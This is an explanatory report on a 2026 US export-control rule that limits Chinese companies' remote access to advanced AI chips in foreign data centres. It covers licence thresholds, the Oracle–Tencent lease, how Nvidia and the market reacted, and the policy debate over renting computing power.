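"Super intelligence" in the press release is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule therefore calls advanced chips "SI semiconductors". These are the same chips that earlier rules covered, and BIS does not require them to run systems more intelligent than ordinary language models.

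### Which shipments need a licence

The control on data centres is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It is an end-use control, so it applies to shipments anywhere in the world. The most important EAR product categories it covers are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Morrison Foerster says it also covers related products that BIS lists under other numbers, along with associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used alongside AI processors, when that memory is a separate item.

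Foreign-made products are often not subject to the EAR if US parts make up only a small share of their value. That allowance does not apply under § 744.24, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a server built in Taiwan or Malaysia.

A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that they will go into a data centre serving a customer covered by the rule on a large enough scale. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A server maker clearly has this knowledge if it ships to a neocloud that has announced ByteDance as its main tenant. It is less likely to have it if the neocloud has no tenants yet, unless it has chosen to ignore warning signs.

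BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Before November, a supplier in Southeast Asia usually had to check only the cloud provider, but it now has to ask about the provider's tenants as well.

The rule covers data-centre customers that are headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent company is. The new control therefore applies to a data centre in Malaysia, Norway or Japan if its customer's head office is in China. Johnson describes the rule as restricting exports to data centres *in* the embargoed countries, but those exports already needed licences.

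BIS also tried to deal with middlemen. The control covers direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. A provider could not avoid it by renting to ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, because its parent is Chinese. Renting through a third party, as Tencent reportedly did with Datasection, would not avoid it either if the supplier knew who would eventually use the chips.

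### What the customer does with the chips

BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered only the training of models for weapons programmes or military intelligence. The new control is not limited to training or to those uses. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep chips out of data centres where Chinese companies could use them for "training or running" advanced models. An assurance that a chatbot is purely commercial, or that its developer trained it elsewhere, therefore does not help a supplier.

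The only exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. BIS said these did not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Tencent, which shows short videos and advertising in WeChat. But the same chips can often both rank videos and train a language model, so a provider would need a way to tell which its customer was doing.

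BIS reviews licence applications for remote access case by case, whereas its policy is generally to refuse when a Chinese company wants to own advanced chips outside China. In principle, Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting approval to rent 5,000 B200s in Johor than to buy them for a building there. How much better depends on how officials use their discretion, and BIS had published no decisions under the new section when it took effect.

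### Chips that change tenants

A provider might install chips for a German carmaker and lease them to Tencent two years later. The lease involves no new shipment, and the original exporter may have known nothing about Tencent. The new section requires a licence for this change of use. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain it, even if that company had no part in the original export.

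Above the threshold, giving a Chinese tenant the use of installed chips now requires a licence. This largely settles whether doing so was an in-country transfer, which had been the weakest point in the legal case for leases.

The section does not make every remote login an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it.

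The control still appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS wrote that it applies to data centres "wherever located", but the requirement depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A chip that Oracle buys and keeps in Texas involves none of these, so Tencent could apparently still rent it from Shenzhen for ordinary commercial work, as ByteDance once rented Oracle's chips in the United States.

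Congress could close that gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access even without a shipment. The bill passed the House partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The control applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips concerned added together. The H100 and the H200 have the same processor speed, and each has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips:

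12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. For 100,000 chips of the same kind, the total is about 1.58 billion, or 132 times the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for the other chips Oracle might have supplied.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | 100,000 chips compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 42 times |
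| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 758 | 132 times |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 300 times |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 222 | 450 to 500 times |

The B300's TPP is surprisingly high because BIS calculates a chip's TPP at each number length it handles and uses the highest result. Nvidia made the B300 especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, at 13,500 to 15,000 trillion operations per second depending on the version. Multiplying by four, the number of bits, gives the range in the table. On 8-bit numbers the B300 is not much faster than a B200. A customer that trains mainly in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would therefore reach the threshold with less useful computing power if it rented B300s rather than B200s.

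The threshold is low for a large AI company but high for most other customers. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, which have about the same processor speed as the H100. A cluster of 758 chips could supply that many hours in about five months. The leading models of 2026 need far more chip-hours. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway, the smallest lease with a reported chip count, come to nearly seven times the threshold.

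Dividing chips among several buildings may not keep a provider below the threshold, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. The definition could cover a lot of ordinary cloud computing, since big providers connect their sites for reliability. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the way linked sites are counted together to be important subjects for public comments.

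BIS is less clear about how to count many small customers. Its introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in China, but elsewhere it refers to "companies". If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, no single customer is near the threshold, but their combined 1,000 chips exceed it. A cautious provider would use the combined total until BIS explained which method it meant.

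### Services that already existed

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. It must have the licence by then, not just have applied for one.

BIS set an unusual penalty for missing the deadline, under which a data centre would "face future export restrictions". BIS did not say that the data centre would be breaking the law, perhaps because the agency's powers are limited. If the chips arrived lawfully and the tenant has not changed, there may be no new export or transfer for which BIS can demand a licence. But BIS can make it hard for the operator to buy more chips, and an operator whose servers will be out of date in a few years has to take that threat seriously.

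BIS took the same approach in May 2025, when it warned foreign companies that they could be added to the Entity List for some kinds of training even if they hadn't violated the EAR. The November rule applies this approach to a much larger group of data centres and adds a date.

This grace period does not cover new chips. If a provider in Johor had installed half of a Chinese customer's servers by 19 November, it could keep running them for 90 days while it sought a licence. It would need a licence before receiving the other half, unless those servers were already on their way and met the conditions of the 30-day exemption.

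### The five-country requirement

The second licence requirement is simpler and in one way much broader. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The 12,000,000 threshold does not apply, and a licence is required even if the tenant has no connection to China. For example, the requirement covers a Malaysian bank buying a single server of B200s for its own fraud detection.

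BIS chose the five countries because it considered them to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement adds to existing ones for arms-embargoed countries and for others in the Middle East and Central Asia.

The rule excludes chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan says the reports are monthly. The exclusion matters because American cloud providers own many of the region's largest clusters, and they can keep equipping data centres in Johor for most customers without waiting for licences. The reports give BIS a regular record of the chips going in.

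The two requirements apply independently, so a provider has to check both. In these examples, each Chinese tenant uses more than the threshold amount.

| Provider and tenant | Location | Data centre control (§ 744.24) | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, renting to Tencent | Malaysia | Licence | No licence, but reports |
| Oracle, renting to a US company | Malaysia | No licence | No licence, but reports |
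| Nscale, renting to Tencent | Indonesia | Licence | Licence |
| Nscale, renting to ByteDance | Norway | Licence | No licence |
| Aolani, renting to a Malaysian company | Malaysia | No licence | Licence |

The document also makes two changes that have little to do with leases. It makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to convince foundries, which make chips for other companies, that their advanced designs are not restricted AI chips. It also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which removes the Biden administration's unenforced controls on exporting the weights of some models. BIS is therefore dropping these controls while restricting the computers on which a Chinese company could train a model abroad.

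### The rule applied to Oracle and Tencent

If Oracle had kept the contract, it would have needed a licence for any further chips it sent to Southeast Asia for Tencent after 19 November. The rule covers all the chips Oracle could plausibly have supplied. Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, and Oracle would have struggled to claim that it didn't know who the customer was, because it had signed a $7 billion contract with Tencent.

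The lease was also clearly large enough to exceed the threshold. Even if all the chips had been A100s, the total would have been 42 times the threshold. To keep every site below it, Oracle would have had to spread the chips over more than 130 unconnected data centres if they were H200s, or about 300 if they were B200s. This would have defeated much of the purpose for Tencent, which wanted more computing power to train larger models.

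The recommender exception would probably not have saved the contract. Tencent might well have used some of the capacity to rank videos or choose advertisements, but it had told investors that it would use new computing power first to train bigger Hunyuan models.

Oracle's American headquarters would have helped it with the five-country requirement. The chips would have gone to a US company, so Oracle could have received them in Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence as long as the exporter filed its reports. Nscale or Aolani would need a licence for the same delivery.

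The data centre control is different because it depends on where the customer is headquartered, and it makes no exception for American providers. In October the lease was legal mainly because Oracle owned the chips, but from 19 November that ownership would no longer have removed the need for a licence.

For any chips already running, Oracle would have had until 17 February to get permission. BIS would have considered the application on its merits, but US officials had reportedly objected to this very contract weeks before, so they would probably have rejected it unless approval was part of a wider bargain with China. By cancelling in early November, Oracle avoided having to apply and had more time to find another tenant.

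### The dispute over earlier data centres

In explaining the new control, BIS said the existing licence requirement already covered chips exported "for" Chinese companies. That could include chips that a provider such as Oracle ordered to fill a contract with a Chinese tenant.

On that reading, the suppliers of some earlier leases may have needed licences that nobody applied for. Any violations could date back to November 2023, when BIS introduced the headquarters test. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for export violations. The maximum penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, so a company that shipped $1 billion worth of servers to a data centre in Johor could face a penalty of up to $2 billion.

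BIS had begun reviewing old shipments before the November rule. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that the headquarters test was still in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains why some companies could have thought otherwise. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test from one section of the EAR to another, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule.

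In the same guidance, BIS said that data centres that might have received chips without a required licence could keep using them until further notice. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, this permission applied to genuine operators that were otherwise complying with the EAR. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily reporting past violations, which the law firm took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

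Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier data centres contestable, and a company accused of an old violation could draw good arguments against them from BIS's own documents. BIS had said twice that providing computing power was outside the EAR. In its May 2025 statement, it described a licence requirement for training on a Chinese company's behalf only where there was knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. That limit would make little sense if every chip installed for a Chinese tenant had needed a licence since 2023.

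The November rule is also evidence against the broad reading. Besides calling the data centre control new, BIS gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. That would be a strange concession if, as the broad reading implies, their business had depended on unlicensed shipments for three years. US courts are also reluctant to let an agency punish a company under an interpretation the agency gave no fair warning of.

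BIS has a reasonable answer in some cases. The 2009 and 2014 opinions were about a service, and they did not permit suppliers to ship any amount of hardware for a known Chinese user. If a provider built a data centre for one Chinese company, to that company's specifications and with its money, a court might decide that the company was the real end user. Oracle's lease had some of these features, since Tencent was to pay 30% in advance for a fixed number of chips. It would be much harder to make this case against a provider that rented spare servers by the hour to hundreds of customers.

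The argument matters more to the companies that supplied and ran the chips than to Tencent, which bought none under the lease. If Oracle had already installed chips for Tencent, cancelling the contract in November did not undo those shipments. Oracle would have more to worry about from its dealings with ByteDance in Malaysia, where it has been supplying computing power for years. BIS has not publicly accused Oracle of a violation in either case.

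## How suppliers, data centres and governments reacted

On 3 November 2026, a day before the cancellation became public, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia had not set such a limit before, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the instruction by word of mouth, and it applied only to new contracts.

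Nvidia had been giving customers worldwide the instruction for several months, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report. Nvidia was therefore limiting Chinese rentals well before BIS issued its remote access rule, and possibly before US officials approached Oracle.

Nvidia has not explained why it put nothing in writing. One possible reason is Chinese competition law. When China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. A memo telling cloud providers to turn away Chinese customers could have been used as evidence against Nvidia.

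It is also unclear what the 51% refers to. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a share of revenue, while Stan later described it as a share of a provider's chips. These shares can differ. If a provider rents 4,500 chips to Chinese companies at $4 an hour and 5,500 to everyone else at $3, its Chinese customers use 45% of the chips but bring in 52% of the revenue.

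Oracle could have kept the Tencent lease and met the limit on either measure, because 100,000 chips were a small part of its business. The limit was a bigger problem for small neoclouds such as Nscale, which depended heavily on ByteDance. A Singaporean provider complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

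Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide," it told the news agency AFP in a statement. Nvidia also argued that US policy had long encouraged cloud companies to build on American technology and win customers in every region, InternetUA reported. That is more an argument against limiting Chinese customers than for it. Nvidia may have hoped that setting a mild limit itself would make a stricter government limit unnecessary.

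If so, it failed within two weeks. Nvidia's limit would have allowed a provider with 100,000 H200s to rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The BIS rule requires a data centre to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than about 758.

### Stricter conditions after the rule

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Three days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026).

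The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. An industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that it was, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Much of the halt followed from the rule, since most buyers in these countries now need a licence. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the halt also covered data centres belonging to American companies, which are exempt from that requirement. If it did, it went further than the law. The accounts also do not mention Brazil, the fifth country on the BIS list.

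Nvidia also began asking neoclouds for a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needed, before allocating them any chips. It can take chips back if the data centre they were for falls behind schedule. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and notes that Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia previously checked mainly the cloud provider. The lists help Nvidia show that it investigated its buyers, but if ByteDance appears on one, Nvidia would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about that customer.

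Sellers of Nvidia chips went further, telling neoclouds that they would not supply chips if any of the resulting capacity would go to Chinese companies, CNBC reported on 26 November. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). It is not known which sellers said this, or how many. The law is much looser, allowing small rentals and letting companies apply for a licence for larger ones.

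A seller still has good reasons to refuse. Whether it needs a licence depends on what it knows about a data centre that another company runs. When a neocloud places its order, it might be renting 500 H200s to Chinese tenants, which is below the threshold, but a few months later it might be renting them 800, and the seller can't easily check. The seller also has to decide how to count linked sites and small customers. These questions don't arise if the neocloud has no Chinese tenants.

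The possible penalty is also large compared with the profit. A seller that earns 10% on a $100 million order makes $10 million, but the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million. If that penalty were the only cost, the seller would do better to refuse whenever it saw more than a 5% chance of paying it in full.

A seller that turned down a customer in late 2026 lost even less, because it could probably find another buyer. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand for its chips far exceeded supply. Server makers also had a warning from earlier in 2026, when US prosecutors charged several senior Supermicro employees with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China.

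Sellers also had to consider BIS's disputed reading of its older rules. If BIS is right, staying below the new threshold would not always protect them. A blanket refusal probably does the most harm to small Chinese firms that want 50 or 100 chips. The rule was not aimed at these firms, and they have few other suppliers.

### Prices inside and outside China

In October, a set of Nvidia B300s that sold for about $600,000 abroad cost about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the same Chinese price and describes it as a black-market price for a rack.

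The "rack" was probably a single server with eight chips, because a full rack of 72 would cost several million dollars even in the United States. Eight chips for $600,000 is $75,000 each, close to the $69,000 per chip that Aolani expected to pay for its B200 servers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in late November sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000, so the two reports seem to describe the same product.

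| Date (2026) | What the price covers | Outside China | In China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | B300 server, sale price | about $600,000 | about $2.8 million | Sputnik |
| Late November | B300 server, asking price | $570,000 to $680,000 (implied) | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| End of October | One B300, rent per hour | $7.72 | not available | The Business Times |
| 24 November | One B300, rent per hour | $7.19 | not available | The Business Times |

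Rents in an index by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, fell 7% in just under four weeks, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reported. Ronit Jain, the start-up's chief executive, did not name any neoclouds but said those in the region that had counted on Chinese customers now had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US".

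Owners were also trying to sell their chips. Three people, including Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips had come up for sale since the rule, including thousands of B300s. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that Duhamel and another source blamed the rule directly, and that one seller had told GPU Mart the same. The listings were offers, not completed sales, and several brokers may have been advertising the same chips.

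B300 prices can rise inside China while they fall outside it because nobody can lawfully move the chips from one market to the other. Renting used to link the two markets, since Chinese companies could rent servers abroad instead of buying smuggled ones. At the end-of-October rate, a server with eight B300s cost about $540,000 a year to rent, so five years' rent came to less than the black-market purchase price, and many companies had little reason to buy.

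The new rule largely cut that connection. Data centres abroad lost some of their best customers, which left them with spare capacity and pushed rents down. Those customers still needed computing power. If more of them tried to get it inside China, they would be competing for a small supply of smuggled and licensed chips, which could push prices up there.

The evidence that this has already happened is weaker than the explanation. Jain said rents had been falling over the course of October, before BIS announced anything, so the rule cannot have started the decline. Nvidia's 51% instruction might have contributed. Rents were still 58% higher than a year earlier, when a B300 cost $4.55 an hour, so data centres with unwanted chips were not selling into a collapsing market. In China, $3.4 million was the highest asking price in November and $2.8 million was a reported sale price in October, so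 the actual increase may have been smaller. Most of the price gap between China and the rest of the world existed before the rule.

At October's prices, anyone who could get a server into China stood to make about $2.2 million before costs. The thousands of surplus chips in Asia, whose owners are in a hurry to sell, are an obvious source for smugglers. Buyers in Shenzhen could still find restricted chips by asking the right person, according to Ferreira, and one vendor there claimed to be selling to Russians and Iranians as well. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that the rule was meant to stop both smuggling and remote access. If smugglers buy up the surplus, the rule may curb remote access while making smuggling more profitable.

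### ByteDance's and Alibaba's leases

Chinese tenants could keep using most of the chips already installed for them because their providers had until 17 February 2027 to get licences. Expansions were disrupted first.

Nscale has to apply for a US licence to keep giving ByteDance access to its chips in Norway and Iceland, Bloomberg reported on 19 November. ByteDance was Nscale's largest customer in 2025. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the licence requirement as a new obstacle to Nscale's planned stock market listing, which was to value the company at $35 billion. Nscale has not publicly confirmed an application, and no BIS decision was reported in November.

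Nscale is one of the better-placed providers because Norway and Iceland are not among the five countries on the BIS list. Aolani's B200s for ByteDance are in Malaysia, which is on the list. Oracle almost certainly faces the February deadline too, for the capacity it rents to ByteDance there.

Lenders reacted within days, and by 18 November banks had paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would have used remotely, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). At October's international price, that sum would buy about 800 B300 servers, or 6,400 chips.

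A week later, Bloomberg reported that four loans totalling $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Banks were asking for export-control clauses before they would lend, but no loan had been reported cancelled (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Yicai Global reported that lenders, citing due diligence, had also delayed a request for loan extensions from a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

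Banks depend on the tenant because the rent repays the loan. If a provider is refused a licence in February, it still owes the bank for the chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia are particularly exposed to this risk. Companies build only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States, according to figures from the bank Natixis in The Business Times. Large American cloud companies can pay for much of their construction from cash flow. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) argues that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's rental market and that the BIS threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

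Less is known about Alibaba. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This would be separate from Alibaba's reported use of chips through Megaspeed. In both reported cases Alibaba used the chips through another company, so a licence application for its capacity might come from a provider the public has not heard of.

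The Chinese companies were not counting on getting licences. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported on 2 December that all three companies were revising their spending plans because of new limits on remote access and closer US scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. An industry insider told Yicai that Chinese companies would keep building computing centres with domestic servers the following year, even if that was slower and less profitable, because none of the big internet companies dared to fall behind in AI.

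### China's threat of countermeasures

When reporters asked about Nvidia's 51% instruction in early November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of it. She said she hoped all parties would provide a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment".

China responded much more harshly to the BIS rule. On 17 November another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for US laws that apply to conduct in other countries. The term fits this rule fairly well, since BIS can now require a Norwegian data centre to get a licence before a Chinese customer uses it.

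The commerce ministry made the more specific threat the same day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported the ministry as saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", but hoped to settle the matter through consultation. Both ministries complained that the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. Neither mentioned Oracle or Tencent in the published remarks.

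*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The threat's conditional wording suggests that China wanted to bargain over the rule at the meeting, and on 26 November Stan still described the countermeasures as a threat. China can retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons makers need, and the United States made concessions to restore the supply.

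But the Chinese government may not want to use much of that leverage on rentals, because the US rule pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips, as Beijing's own import policy does. Beijing can sincerely object to the rule in principle even as Chinese chipmakers gain customers from it.

### Malaysia and the other listed countries

On 18 November Malaysia said data centres in the country had to comply with the rule, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and its operators need a steady supply of American chips, so it had little to gain from opposing the rule. It had already introduced its own rule in July 2025, which requires companies to get a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it.

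According to Tan, by 24 November the government was also preparing an advisory to warn data centre operators about companies on US blacklists, after the United States targeted entities in Malaysia. An advisory is a fairly light measure because it leaves operators to check their own customers, but an operator that ignores it will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know a customer was blacklisted.

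In 2025, before the rule, Singapore's government said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expected companies in Singapore to take them into account. It has acted when it suspected a crime under its own law. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

Thailand could lose a lot of Chinese investment. This year it approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) ByteDance project to add servers for TikTok, and the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have set up AI services in the country, according to Yicai Global. Even if the exception for recommender systems covers TikTok's servers, the project would need licences to bring advanced chips into Thailand. In Indonesia, Nscale's planned lease to Tencent now depends on US licences too.

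Chen Jingwei, a data centre expert, told Yicai that operators in Southeast Asia would look for customers outside China or try other chips, including Chinese ones, though he thought the Chinese chips still needed time to mature. Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips to keep a Chinese tenant would also carry a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world could violate US export controls.

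## The dispute over limiting rented computing power

BIS put the remote access rule into effect before the public could comment on it, so a limit on renting is already in place while the debate over whether to have one continues. BIS could still change the rule, and the Senate has not yet voted on the Remote Access Security Act.

Some members of both parties in Congress want limits. The Senate bill's backers include the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has also called for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to computing power. Nvidia is the best-known opponent. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, 2026) found that industry groups and foreign governments were also wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international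 service.

### Using a chip without owning it

Supporters of limits argue that a company can train a model on chips it does not own, so it is inconsistent to restrict sales of a chip while letting the same customer rent it. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Supporters also worry about military use. According to Tan, at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have tried to get access to restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

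Owning chips matters for some military purposes, because an autonomous weapon needs its processor on board and a commander may not be able to rely on a data centre abroad. But Tan considers rented chips more than enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work, which are nearly all the uses that worry supporters of limits.

Another reply is that individual rentals are too small to matter. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan describes as enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few depends on the model. If the chips were B200s, they could have supplied in about three weeks the computing power that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, its 2024 model. The leading models of 2026 need far more, but Tencent's lease with Oracle was more than 40 times as large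 as INF Tech's.

The inconsistency argument weakened in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licences for H200s going to China itself. Three days earlier, the House had voted to restrict remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the two developments sent mixed signals. If Tencent is allowed to own an H200 in Shenzhen, it is hard to see why renting one in Johor is more dangerous. Supporters of restricting remote access can reply that the H200 policy includes caps and disclosure requirements, which the leases lacked, and that it does not cover the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies were renting.

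### Watching the customer and cutting it off

Supporters of renting point out that the provider keeps the hardware. Oracle could have disconnected Tencent remotely, but nobody in the United States can switch off a server smuggled to Shenzhen.

Disconnecting a customer stops any unfinished training run and any service running on the rented chips, but it does not affect a model the customer has already downloaded. The power to disconnect a customer is therefore most useful to a government that learns early what the customer is training.

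A provider can tell how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much electricity, without looking at the customer's data. It can also measure the traffic between the chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions tends to rise and fall over the day. These patterns can suggest that a customer is training a large model, but they don't show whether the model is for online shopping or military use.

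To learn that, the provider would have to examine the work itself. Cloud companies generally say they do not do this, partly to protect their customers' privacy, though Tan says they are technically able to. US intelligence agencies could also benefit, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan leaves open how valuable that information would be.

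Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because Washington has more power to collect intelligence inside the United States. If so, the customers most worth monitoring will tend to avoid the United States, where monitoring them is easiest. A lease from Oracle in Malaysia would at least have involved an American provider, unlike Tencent's lease from Datasection.

There is little public evidence that the government used what it could see of the rental market. When BIS announced the rule, it did not say how much computing power restricted users were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. Cassia King, who wrote *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, did not know of any provider that shared such figures with the government.

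Licences could strengthen the argument for supervised renting. According to Fenwick, a law firm, the January chip policy already requires exporters to verify that remote customers will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS. BIS could put similar conditions on a lease and require regular reports. It has long been able to attach conditions about remote use to its chip export licences but, according to Tan, had not historically done so.

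### Revenue and dependence on US technology

Nvidia defended renting in March, when reporters asked about ByteDance's planned use of B200s in Malaysia. Its spokesperson said the export rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. In the statement, published by Wccftech, Nvidia also said the controls had already given up the Chinese market to foreign competitors and warned against losing the rest of Asia.

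Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, answers that the United States should export computing power, "just not to China". While chips are scarce, this loses Nvidia and Oracle few sales, because they can usually sell to someone else. They could lose more once supply catches up. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists lost market share abroad among the possible drawbacks of wider controls.

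Data centres in Southeast Asia might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid paying to check every tenant. They would struggle to get those chips for now. Tan wrote in May that Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips to export. But Tan expects the region's market for data centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so losing it would eventually be expensive.

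Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Jensen Huang's broader argument that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on US computing power. This argument has a practical basis, because engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write code for Nvidia's software, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time and money.

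However, renting did not prevent Chinese companies from switching to domestic chips, though it may have slowed them. They were already running many of their models on domestic chips while renting was legal, so Huawei gained customers even then.

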